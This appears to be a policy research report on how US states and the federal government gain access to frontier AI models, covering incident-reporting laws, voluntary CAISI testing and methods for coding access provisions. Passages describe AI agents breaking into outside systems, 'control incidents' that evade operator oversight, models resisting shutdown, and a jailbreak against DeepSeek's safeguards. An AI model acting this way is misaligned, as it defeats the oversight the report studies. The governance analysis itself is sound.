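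Broadband Breakfast describes further steps in 2026. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sought comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a state law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. By then Colorado had replaced its 2024 act, while lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were pending. The legislative record shows exactly when Colorado made that change, but cannot show how much the lawsuits influenced it.

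Federal pressure can also stop a state from creating a right. In Utah, Doug Fiefia's bill HB 286 would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia told the December panel that Keith covered that he plans to bring it back.

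The main proposals in Congress combine new federal access with limits on the states. The June 2026 discussion draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the federal government. It would also have placed a three-year freeze on state laws, which 203 state lawmakers from 42 states protested in a letter. States could still have regulated models after deployment and passed general laws that also affect AI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

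*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that in July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. The bill's preemption clause, as quoted by Broadband Breakfast, targets "new substantive obligations" that states place on developers. The coding depends on what "new" means. If it covers only duties that states create after the federal law, California would keep SB 53 intact but could not shorten its 15-day deadline. If courts read the clause more broadly, it might also preempt existing duties.

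Supporters of one national rule argue mainly from cost. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cautions that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, and reporting duties for a few frontier developers probably account for little of it, especially since California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions. A more relevant concern, raised by CCIA head Matt Schruers, is that additional states may define AI products differently and leave developers unsure which rules apply.

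Defenders of state laws reply that Congress has had years to act and has not. Fiefia argues that states can try different approaches and give federal lawmakers examples to build on. But he also thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the risks frontier laws address. His case for a Utah frontier law is therefore strongest while Congress does nothing. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. He argues that if the federal law were strong enough, ordinary legal rules could settle any direct conflicts with state law.

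Trahan has since moved towards Butler's position. On 19 November 2026 she published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand. That test could be difficult to apply. If the federal law required reports of many kinds of incident within seven days, and a state required reports of fewer kinds within 48 hours, someone would have to decide whether the broader or the faster law was more protective. Comparing the laws one provision at a time would at least identify the specific points of disagreement.

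By early December 2026, no federal statute had displaced a state frontier law. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. Lau and colleagues write that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

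### Proposals to widen access

In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to California's law. He asked how the state could extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The resulting report, released on 18 November, would restore much of what legislators had cut from SB 53 fourteen months earlier. CalMatters reports that it would:

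- shorten the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and expand the reporting of incidents to government;
- extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees;
- require independent audits by organisations that the state licenses;
- make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

The agencies also recommended a power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) adds that independent testing would cover training, development and deployment.

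Illinois receives a redacted copy of the audit report. California's licensed verifiers would instead have to give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. California might also assign auditors to companies. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories that invite them in. State assignment would reduce that pressure but would require officials who can tell a competent auditor from a poor one.

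The objection that a company needs time to investigate is even stronger against a 48-hour deadline than it was against a 15-day one. On the second day, an engineer may know that a model reached an outside server but not how. A short first report followed by a fuller one would answer much of this objection, and SB 53 already allows developers to amend their reports. However, California would get early notice only if the 48 hours began at the first credible signs of an incident, not at the end of the company's investigation.

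The recommendations have no legal force. On 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). He was ready to call a special session if legislative leaders were willing. Otherwise, he expected the new administration to finish the work five or six months later (KALW, *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office*, 2026). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting" and shutdown authority. At the start of December the measures were still proposals, and legislators were not due back in Sacramento until the 7th.

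Even if the bill passed in December, the shorter deadline might not take effect that month. Under California's constitution, an ordinary statute from a special session takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends. Legislators can make an urgent bill take effect immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote.

A federal bill would also widen access. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in the House on 25 June 2026 (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). The bill would require developers to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering it. For the most serious incidents, Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs within 48 hours.

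Moran's bill would require developers to report some risks before anyone is hurt. The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists attempts by a model to evade oversight or resist shutdown, theft of model weights, and capabilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers would also have to report evidence that a model can, on its own, speed up the development of more powerful AI. Some capabilities would therefore be reportable even if the model had never misused them.

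The bill's weak point is that its duties would apply only to models that Commerce designates as meeting certain capability thresholds. If the department designated none, no developer would owe a report, even with the statute in force. Designation could be especially difficult for a model that a company uses only in-house, because officials may not know it exists. Moran now co-chairs a House caucus on AI safety, but his bill had not become law by early December, and it too will lapse in January unless both chambers pass it.

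### Coding the record provision by provision

Researchers who study coups or protests often use event data, a list in which each row is one dated occurrence. The same method suits access rights, with a single provision as the unit. A provision here covers one kind of information that one group must give, or is legally protected in giving, to one recipient. SB 53's ordinary incident report and its 24-hour warning count as separate provisions because they can go to different authorities.

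For each provision, the coder records who owes the information, who receives it, the deadline and the type of legal instrument. The coder also enters the dates when the provision was enacted, took effect, was suspended and was repealed, leaving a blank for any event that has not happened. A court order blocking a duty would count as a suspension, and the duty would resume when the order ended.

Each change receives one of four codes:

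- **New**: a right begins where none existed.
- **Widened**: the right covers more developers, models, events or people, or brings fuller or faster information.
- **Narrowed**: the right covers less, or brings less detailed or slower information.
- **Repealed**: the right ends.

When one amendment both widens and narrows access, for example by shortening a deadline and exempting some companies, the coder records two events. The number of provisions in force at the end of a year is the number at the start, plus those that took effect or resumed, minus those that ended or were suspended. Widening and narrowing don't change this number, so they must be counted separately.

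Pending bills belong in a separate list because they give officials no rights until they pass. The series also excludes political demands without legal force, such as the White House's October 2026 call for immediate incident disclosure, described in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

Counted by these rules, the 2023 federal order contained four provisions, covering training activities, model weights, red-team results and computing clusters. SB 53 contains seven, covering safety frameworks, basic transparency reports, the risk summaries that large developers add to those reports, incident reports, 24-hour warnings, internal-use summaries and employees' protected disclosures to the attorney general. The table leaves out general laws, such as those granting subpoena powers.

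| Date | Federal provisions in force | California provisions in force | Laws and orders on frontier oversight, enacted and not repealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 0 (4 ordered, not yet in effect) | 0 | 1 |
| End of 2024 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| End of 2025 | 0 | 0 (7 enacted, not yet in effect) | 1 |
| Early December 2026 | 0 | 7 | 4 |

The last column stays at one for three years, while the number of provisions in force rises from zero to four and then returns to zero. Biden's order accounts for the first two entries and SB 53 for the third, so a count of laws at the end of each year would not show the drop to zero. Neither the federal government nor California had a frontier-specific access right in force between 20 January 2025 and 1 January 2026.

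In 2026 the count of laws overstates the growth in access. All seven provisions in force come from SB 53. The count also includes a June 2026 executive order that asks developers for early access to their models but does not require it, and two California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set up a system for verifying and registering AI auditors but do not require developers to use them.

A count of provisions can rise even as officials lose their earliest notice of a new model. The count here rises from four to seven, but no California provision replaces the federal reports on planned training runs or computing clusters. An indicator should therefore include the list of provisions along with the number.

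Narrowing is easiest to see by treating the cuts to SB 53 as if legislators had made them to a law already in force:

| Change | Code | Change in number of laws | Change in number of provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits from 2030 dropped | Repealed before taking effect | None | None (one fewer from 2030) |
| Revenue threshold raised to $500 million | Narrowed: fewer large developers | None | None |
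| Some incident categories limited to actual harm | Narrowed: fewer events | None | None |
| Contractors lose whistleblower protection | Narrowed: fewer people | None | None |
| Maximum penalty cut to $1 million | No change to the right; record under enforcement | None | None |

The number of laws would stay at one throughout, and the number of provisions in force would not change until 2030, but the event codes record the losses on the day they occur. In reality, legislators made these cuts before the bill became law, so California never held the broader rights. The cuts therefore belong in the list of bill versions, not in the series of losses.

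Coders will disagree most about where one provision ends and the next begins. One might treat SB 53's transparency report as a single provision, while another might separate the basic facts from the risk summaries, as the table does. Two people should divide each text independently, publish how often they agreed, and settle the rules for dividing texts before calculating any trend. The codes also record only the direction of a change. Removing contractors and raising the revenue threshold each count as one narrowing, although one may reduce the information officials receive far more than the other.

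## Voluntary testing agreements and pledges: evidence from agreements and agency output

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, so a count of statutes or legal provisions leaves out this testing. The evidence for this channel is the agreements, related orders and pledges, and whatever the testing agencies publish.

### How a testing agreement works

CAISI made its first agreements in 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said then that CAISI had renegotiated the older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson calling the two older partnerships "ongoing" and reports that their memoranda of understanding were updated.

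Under such an agreement, the developer supplies a model before release. It often sends a version with safeguards reduced or removed, because safeguards can hide what evaluators need to measure. For example, if a finished model refuses to plan an attack on a power grid, as it should, the refusal shows that the safeguard worked but gives little idea of what the model could do for someone who bypassed it. The agreements also cover assessment after release and other research.

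CAISI runs the tests. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. The 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments, which goes beyond the task list the Commerce Department gave the centre a year earlier. That list had the centre leading "unclassified evaluations", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. NIST expects the exchange to lead to "voluntary product improvements", which means the developer decides what to fix and when to release.

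Most other terms are not public. NIST's announcement gives no number of days, list of models a developer must submit, rule on who may publish the results, or procedure for ending an agreement. Since no law requires developers to take part, either side can presumably stop, perhaps after an undisclosed notice period. A coder can record who signed, which stages the agreement covers and whether it allows classified testing, but must leave the other fields blank.

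Even the public terms can be taken offline. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, reports that White House officials told CAISI to take down the May announcement while they completed an executive order. Nothing suggests that the agreements ended when the page was removed. A coder who checked only the live site that month might have wrongly recorded a loss of access, so anyone tracking access over time should save dated copies.

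Developers publish some of UK AISI's results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none from CAISI. A credited finding is better evidence of access in practice than a signed agreement, because the institute must have had the model to find the flaw. The lack of credits for CAISI is harder to interpret, because the centre may have found less, its findings may be classified, and the developer chooses what goes into the card.

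### CAISI's record

CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations is good evidence that developers provided models, since some of those models were still unreleased. The total is a poor basis for measuring a trend, because NIST did not name the models or say how many tests took place before release. A model tested for both cyber and biological capabilities might also count as either one evaluation or two.

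A full report contains much more information, as CAISI's 2025 evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek shows. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the centre ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique to get past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. However, anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI did not need the company's agreement to test them, and the report is better evidence of the centre's skill than of its access.

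In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the new executive order. Hindustan Times adds that the centre continued evaluating models internally. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The article, published in November, mentions no reply to Congress, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions about the centre.

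CAISI has also changed leaders repeatedly. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director of CAISI.

CAISI's budget is $10 million if only its appropriation is counted. Transformer puts this year's funds at about $15 million because it adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan. UK AISI has about eight times the appropriation, but less than six times the larger sum. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million, so the sources broadly agree. The bill that a House committee advanced in June would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules then allowed.

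Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others expect the centre to gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. Outsiders could judge between these views more easily if CAISI still published its findings.

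Two sources told Transformer that CAISI's testing continued as before. But the same article suggests that CAISI's results had little influence on the Commerce Department's decision to impose export controls on Mythos and Fable, even though CAISI appears to have tested the model only days earlier. The government had access and some technical understanding, but the people who made the decision relied on other advice.

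### More access on paper, less published

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a second federal route to unreleased models on 2 June 2026. It requires the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide, using a classified benchmark, which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to them for up to 30 days. The order gives NIST only a consulting role, and some officials complained that a new group would duplicate CAISI's work.

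In the White House text, the window comes before release to "other trusted partners", a group that developers and the government choose together to receive the model early. News reports often describe it instead as the 30 days before public release. The partners may have the model for weeks before the public does, so counting back from the public launch could give the wrong dates for the window.

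The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but backed by substantial institutional machinery. It also calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation, which is hard to reconcile with the agreements CAISI had signed a month before. The administration had ended Biden's compulsory reports, which the new order does not bring back, but it never ended the voluntary testing. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, was therefore only partly right when he said the administration had discovered the need to redo something it "hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026).

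Officials finished the framework for the 30-day reviews by the start of August but did not publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report based on Axios. A White House official said that a document need not be public just because it is unclassified. More than 25 organisations from the political left and right then wrote a letter asking for the framework's release. Stan (2026) discusses the letter in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* and reports that the White House had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its previews. The coalition argues that the largest laboratories benefit when only they know the rules. The White House official had said that the administration was working with many more companies than the three best-known ones,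 but outsiders cannot check this without the framework or a list of participants.

CBS News reports in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place. OpenAI's submission of its Astra model is publicly known because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to mention it.

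| Date | Access on paper | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–2025 | Agreements with two developers | Some evaluations, including the DeepSeek report |
| May 2026 | Agreements with five developers | A total of more than 40 evaluations, in an announcement later taken down |
| June 2026 | Reviews of up to 30 days under the executive order | The order; CAISI told to stop publishing model assessments |
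| August 2026 | Framework for those reviews completed | No text |
| October 2026 | Federal demand for immediate incident disclosure; voluntary sharing of incidents and near misses | Guidance on incidents; still no model assessments |

A count of agreements and orders would rise throughout this period, while a count of published evaluations would fall to zero. Averaging the two would hide both trends. They belong in separate series because the government may well be learning more about frontier models while the public learns less about the government's findings.

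### Pledges with unclear force

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It also promises to hire an independent external auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent board committee receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

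In the quoted text, the reports go no further than the board. None of the four promises obliges a company to show the government a model, a test result or an audit. The Accord therefore creates no new access channel, although it could produce records that officials later request. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the administration announced no means of enforcement. Consumer protection law might still apply if a company advertised an audit that it never commissioned.

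Four of the five developers with announced CAISI testing agreements also signed the Accord, so adding the two lists would count them twice. Microsoft, the fifth, did not sign. Meta and Nvidia signed but have no announced testing agreements.

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI.) The force soon announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, but it cited no legal duty and stated no penalty. Hoefer reports that the force then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

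The demand may become law, since Clayton said on 17 October that the force was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, 2026). The force's recommendations are due by the beginning of February 2027, within 120 days of its creation. Clayton's deputy, Scott Kupor, said of waiting for companies' own assurances, "We're not just going to sit around", and suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance (MeriTalk, 2026).

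On 16 October CAISI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and evaluate AI agents. The practices focus on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. Under the practices, according to The Vanguard USA, developers should share information about control incidents and near misses with CAISI and the NSA, and tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate.

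These practices cover far more events than the state laws do, because a control incident counts even if it harms nobody outside the company. The Tamarack model's login to a supplier's server would qualify, but Tamarack would face no penalty for not reporting it to CAISI or the NSA. Coders also need to check which definition a report uses. The usual definition makes this event a near miss, but the federal practices would class it as an incident, so a count that combined reports made under both definitions would be meaningless.

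The document also qualifies the claim that CAISI has stopped publishing. The centre has stopped issuing assessments of models, but still issues guidance.

### The argument that voluntary access is fragile

Critics of voluntary testing argue that either side can easily leave. A developer that dislikes a finding can decline to submit its next model, and an administration that dislikes a developer, or testing in general, can let an agreement lapse. The critics are right about the law, since Order 14409 creates no enforceable rights and cannot be read to make review mandatory. However, there is no public record of a developer leaving a CAISI agreement.

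The secrecy of the terms makes the danger worse. If a developer cut the testing period from 30 days to ten, or stopped sending versions without safeguards, Congress and the press would have no earlier terms to compare with the new ones. Secrecy also removes much of the embarrassment that might deter a developer from withdrawing. There are reasons to keep some details secret, since a developer that knew the exact benchmark could train its model to score just below the threshold. That concern applies less to the length of the access period or the rules for ending an agreement.

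Developers have a motive to cut access short because a company that waits for officials while a rival releases a similar model may lose customers. The bargaining over the executive order shows how much companies care about time. A draft allowed up to 90 days, companies asked for 14, and the two sides settled on 30, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. Waiting is less risky for each company if all the leading developers take part, but the risk rises again if an important competitor, at home or abroad, stays out.

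Agencies that rely on companies' goodwill may also avoid offending them. This premise has the least direct evidence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes possible conflicts of interest and an imbalance of power between developers and private evaluators, and the same could be true of a small government office. But the known order to stop publishing came from the White House, and OpenAI, which CAISI tests, was lobbying at the time to strengthen the centre.

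The premises suggest that access is most likely to fail when it matters most, which is when the model is powerful, the race is close and the test result is unwelcome. They do not show that access has failed. The documented losses so far originated with the government and affected what the public sees.

### The case for voluntary access

Voluntary access can begin quickly. CAISI added three developers in a single announcement, while Illinois's audit requirement was set to start about eighteen months after the governor signed it. Agencies can also change what they test as models change, without waiting for a legislature to act.

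Voluntary agreements can also give the government deeper access than American law does. No state or federal statute entitles officials to run a frontier model with its safeguards removed, but CAISI's partners frequently let it do so. Even the European Commission's power to inspect models is conditional and may not extend to unreleased ones.

Voluntary testing can also encourage candour. Hoefer explains that a frank incident report, which details what failed and when engineers knew, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to someone trying to prevent the next failure. An engineer may talk more freely about a result she only half understands when helping with a joint test than when answering a legal demand. The protection is limited, because a promise of confidentiality may not keep a file out of a later lawsuit.

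The renewal of the voluntary agreements is the best evidence against the claim that they are fragile. The two agreements made in 2024 survived the change of administration that ended the compulsory reports. FedScoop noted in June 2025 that the renamed centre would keep working on them, and a year later the centre had updated both and added three more. On this evidence, voluntary access was more durable than compulsory access. But the comparison covers only one change of administration and two companies, and it is a little unfair to compulsory access because the duty to report rested on an executive order, not a statute.

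Supporters see the Accord as a similar first step. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it in many ways a positive move towards self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions of frontier governance unanswered. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, welcomed the June order but argued that the government must be able to block dangerous releases. His objection is partly about a power other than access, since an agency that obtains a model voluntarily may still need a law to stop its release.

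### Access for political ends

Some people worry more about how an administration might use voluntary access than about losing it. Under the June order, officials help select the trusted partners that receive a model early. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, who later praised the Accord, as warning that such moves could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The article cites the Defense Department's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic has sued to overturn the decision.

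There is no public evidence that officials have used a test result to punish a developer, but fear of punishment could itself affect access. A company on bad terms with the White House might share less, or it might share more than it wants to in order to avoid reprisals. In the second case, the number of agreements would look healthy even though participation was much less voluntary.

An indicator can record which office receives the results, who decides that a model falls under the review, and whether a developer can appeal, though it cannot measure officials' motives. These records would show a shift from civilian scientists to security or political staff even if the number of models tested stayed the same.

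### What can be counted

The simplest measure is the number of developers with agreements, which was five in May 2026. This number has to be compared with a list of all frontier developers, which the New York and Illinois registers should help to supply from 2027. It also doesn't distinguish between an agreement that a developer uses for every model and one it never uses.

The share of major releases that the government tested beforehand is a better measure of practice. It is hard to calculate, mainly because a release that nobody comments on may or may not have been tested. Suppose developers release ten major models in a year. System cards or officials confirm prior testing for four, a developer admits that one went untested, and nobody comments on the other five. The true share is then between 40% and 90%. The indicator should be published as that range, with a narrower range counted as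 an improvement in transparency. Publishing only the 40% figure would treat undisclosed tests as if they had never happened.

The number of days evaluators have access to a model before its release shows whether they had time to do useful work. The count should run from the day they receive a working model to the day of release, and the date they receive the final version should be recorded separately. If a developer delivers a model on 1 March, changes it substantially on 20 March and releases it on 31 March, evaluators had 30 days with some version but only 11 with the one the public received. CAISI and the developers have these dates but are not required to publish them.

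Published results are the easiest to count, provided that assessments of named models, totals without details, and general guidance are counted separately. CAISI's assessments stopped in June 2026. One can also count the findings that developers credit to UK AISI in their system cards.

All four measures count a shallow test the same as a thorough one. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies evaluations of AI agents, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only whether an agent had booked the right flight, so they could miss a serious mistake along the way. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to make results informative outside the settings tested. A government could test every major release for 30 days and still misjudge what the models will do once people use them.

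## Scoring the depth and breadth of access: coding legal texts and agreements

To tell shallow access from deep access, someone has to read each law or agreement and grade the access it provides, which researchers call coding. The coder works from a codebook, which lists the questions, gives ordered answers for each (for example, from 0 for no access to 3 for the deepest) and sets rules for doubtful cases.

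### A precedent from freedom of information

The closest precedent is the Global Right to Information Rating, which grades national freedom-of-information laws. The Centre for Law and Democracy in Canada and Access Info Europe in Spain launched it in 2011. Freedom-of-information laws give the public access to government records, while frontier AI laws give governments access to company records, but scoring either kind of law requires turning legal wording into numbers.

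The codebook has 61 indicators worth up to 150 points in total, according to the Centre for Law and Democracy's *Note on the Application of the RTI Rating Methodology* (2026). A law's scope, request procedure, exceptions and appeals are worth up to 30 points each. Promotional measures are worth up to 16 points, sanctions and protections 8, and the basic right of access 6.

RTI Rating's *Afghanistan*, the scoresheet for one country, shows the codebook in use. One indicator gives a law 1 point if officials must answer requests within 20 working days and 2 points if they must answer within 10. Another starts at 10 points and deducts one for every exception that goes beyond an agreed list. The sheet lists the relevant article beside each score, often with a comment, so readers can see which judgements they disagree with. For example, Afghan law did not directly require officials to acknowledge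 a request within five days, but the coder gave full marks because another deadline strongly implied it.

Researchers also rescored countries that colleagues had assessed, without seeing the earlier scores, and local experts reviewed most of the results. The methodology note warns against drawing strong conclusions from small differences, but it does not report how often scorers agreed.

RTI Rating's *By Country* now ranks 142 countries. Afghanistan leads with 139 points, followed by Mexico with 136 and Serbia with 135. The United States has 82 and Germany 55. The rating covers only the law, and countries can implement good laws poorly. Two years after Afghanistan adopted its 2018 law, the monitoring group Integrity Watch Afghanistan graded its implementation as mediocre and gave public authorities red grades in all three areas it assessed, according to RTI Evaluation's *Afghanistan*. Amnesty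 International (2020) reported that 30 Afghan media organisations said officials, including those at the Supreme Court and the Ministry of Defence, were refusing them information.

The two highest scores are also out of date. Both match those the Centre for Law and Democracy (2018) announced eight years ago. The Afghan score dates from January 2020, before the Taliban took power, and *Factsheet Afghanistan* (2025) describes the legal status of earlier legislation as unclear. Mexico dissolved its information commission in November 2024 (Michener and Kwoka 2025) and published a new transparency law the following March (Baker McKenzie, *Mexico*). The organisations still add new laws, since the country table includes a Cuban law from 2026, but the changes in Afghanistan and Mexico have not affected the top two scores. An indicator meant to make repeal visible needs a date on every score and a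 rule that a law is scored again after any amendment, repeal or change of regime.

### Measuring agreement between coders

Once two people have coded a text independently, the simplest measure of reliability is the share of answers on which they agree, but some agreement would occur even if both were guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

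A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Suppose two coders read 20 provisions and decide whether each covers models that a developer uses only in-house.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Coder A: no | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 20 |

The two coders agree on 15 of the 20, or 0.75. Coder A answers yes 60% of the time and coder B 55%. If they answered at random at those rates, both would say yes in 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 of cases and both would say no in 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18, so chance agreement is 0.51. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.51) ÷ (1 − 0.51), or about 0.49.

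Kappa can mislead when nearly all the answers are the same, which is likely with laws on frontier AI. Suppose the coders now decide whether each provision lets officials inspect a model. They agree on "no" for 17 and "yes" for one, and disagree on the other two, with each coder saying yes once. They agree 90% of the time, but they would be expected to agree 82% of the time by chance, so kappa falls to 0.44. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of interrupting AI agents, had this problem when most of its incidents fell into one category. Its kappas for three coding decisions were 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32, and it recommends reading kappa together with the raw agreement rate.

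There is no settled standard for a good kappa. *LAMUS* (2026), which presents a dataset of legal arguments from American court decisions, reprints a widely used scale on which 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial and anything higher is almost perfect. In line with that scale, *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) described its kappa of 0.65 as substantial. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) had legal experts judge whether excerpts of technical documentation complied with the EU AI Act. It reported 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that allows for more than two coders, and considered this too low for strong conclusions. Because changes in the indicator may influence legislation, the more cautious reading suits it better.

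Where coders disagree is often more useful to know than their overall agreement score. In *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026), two people classified 75 cases under Australian universities' rules on generative AI. They agreed on 43, for a kappa of 0.395, and 21 of their 32 disagreements fell at two boundaries, one of them between a potential breach and a clear prohibition. Kappa was 0.824 on the narrower question of disclosure. A team developing a codebook should therefore test it on a few texts, find the boundaries where coders split, and rewrite those answers first. If the scale runs from 0 to 3, the team should also report a weighted kappa, which treats a split between 1 and 2 as less serious than one between 0 and 3.

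### How deep access goes

Most current scales of depth build on terms that *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) borrowed from software testing. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each word. White-box access gives the evaluator all of the model's internals, including the weights and the activations (the numbers a model computes while processing an input), and lets them retrain the model. Evaluators cannot reliably find backdoors (hidden behaviours that particular inputs trigger) through queries alone, because they cannot try every input.

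Casper and colleagues added a fourth category, outside-the-box access, which covers the developer's code, training data, documentation and internal test results. An evaluator with the full weights but none of this material cannot check how the developer chose its training data. Depth therefore already had at least two dimensions in 2024, access to the model and access to information about its development. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended black-box access as the necessary minimum, partly because it works with any model and carries less risk than deeper access. The two positions are compatible, since Casper and colleagues explain what evaluators miss when they have only that minimum.

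*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., January 2026) combines both dimensions with time to form three access levels. Each level includes the access granted at the levels below it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions without safety training; the model's written reasoning | System prompt, topics in the training data, safeguards and their performance | At least 20 business days |
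| AL2 | Retraining on the evaluator's own data, word probabilities, responses of safety filters | Tool settings and detailed methods of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Activations and other internals, full access to safety filters | Contents of datasets, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

The levels are an attempt to specify the "appropriate" access that the EU Code of Practice promises outside evaluators but does not define concretely. In the taxonomy's interpretation, AL1 is the minimum under the Code and AL2 is the state of the art. AL3 went beyond anything outside evaluators had publicly tried on a closed model.

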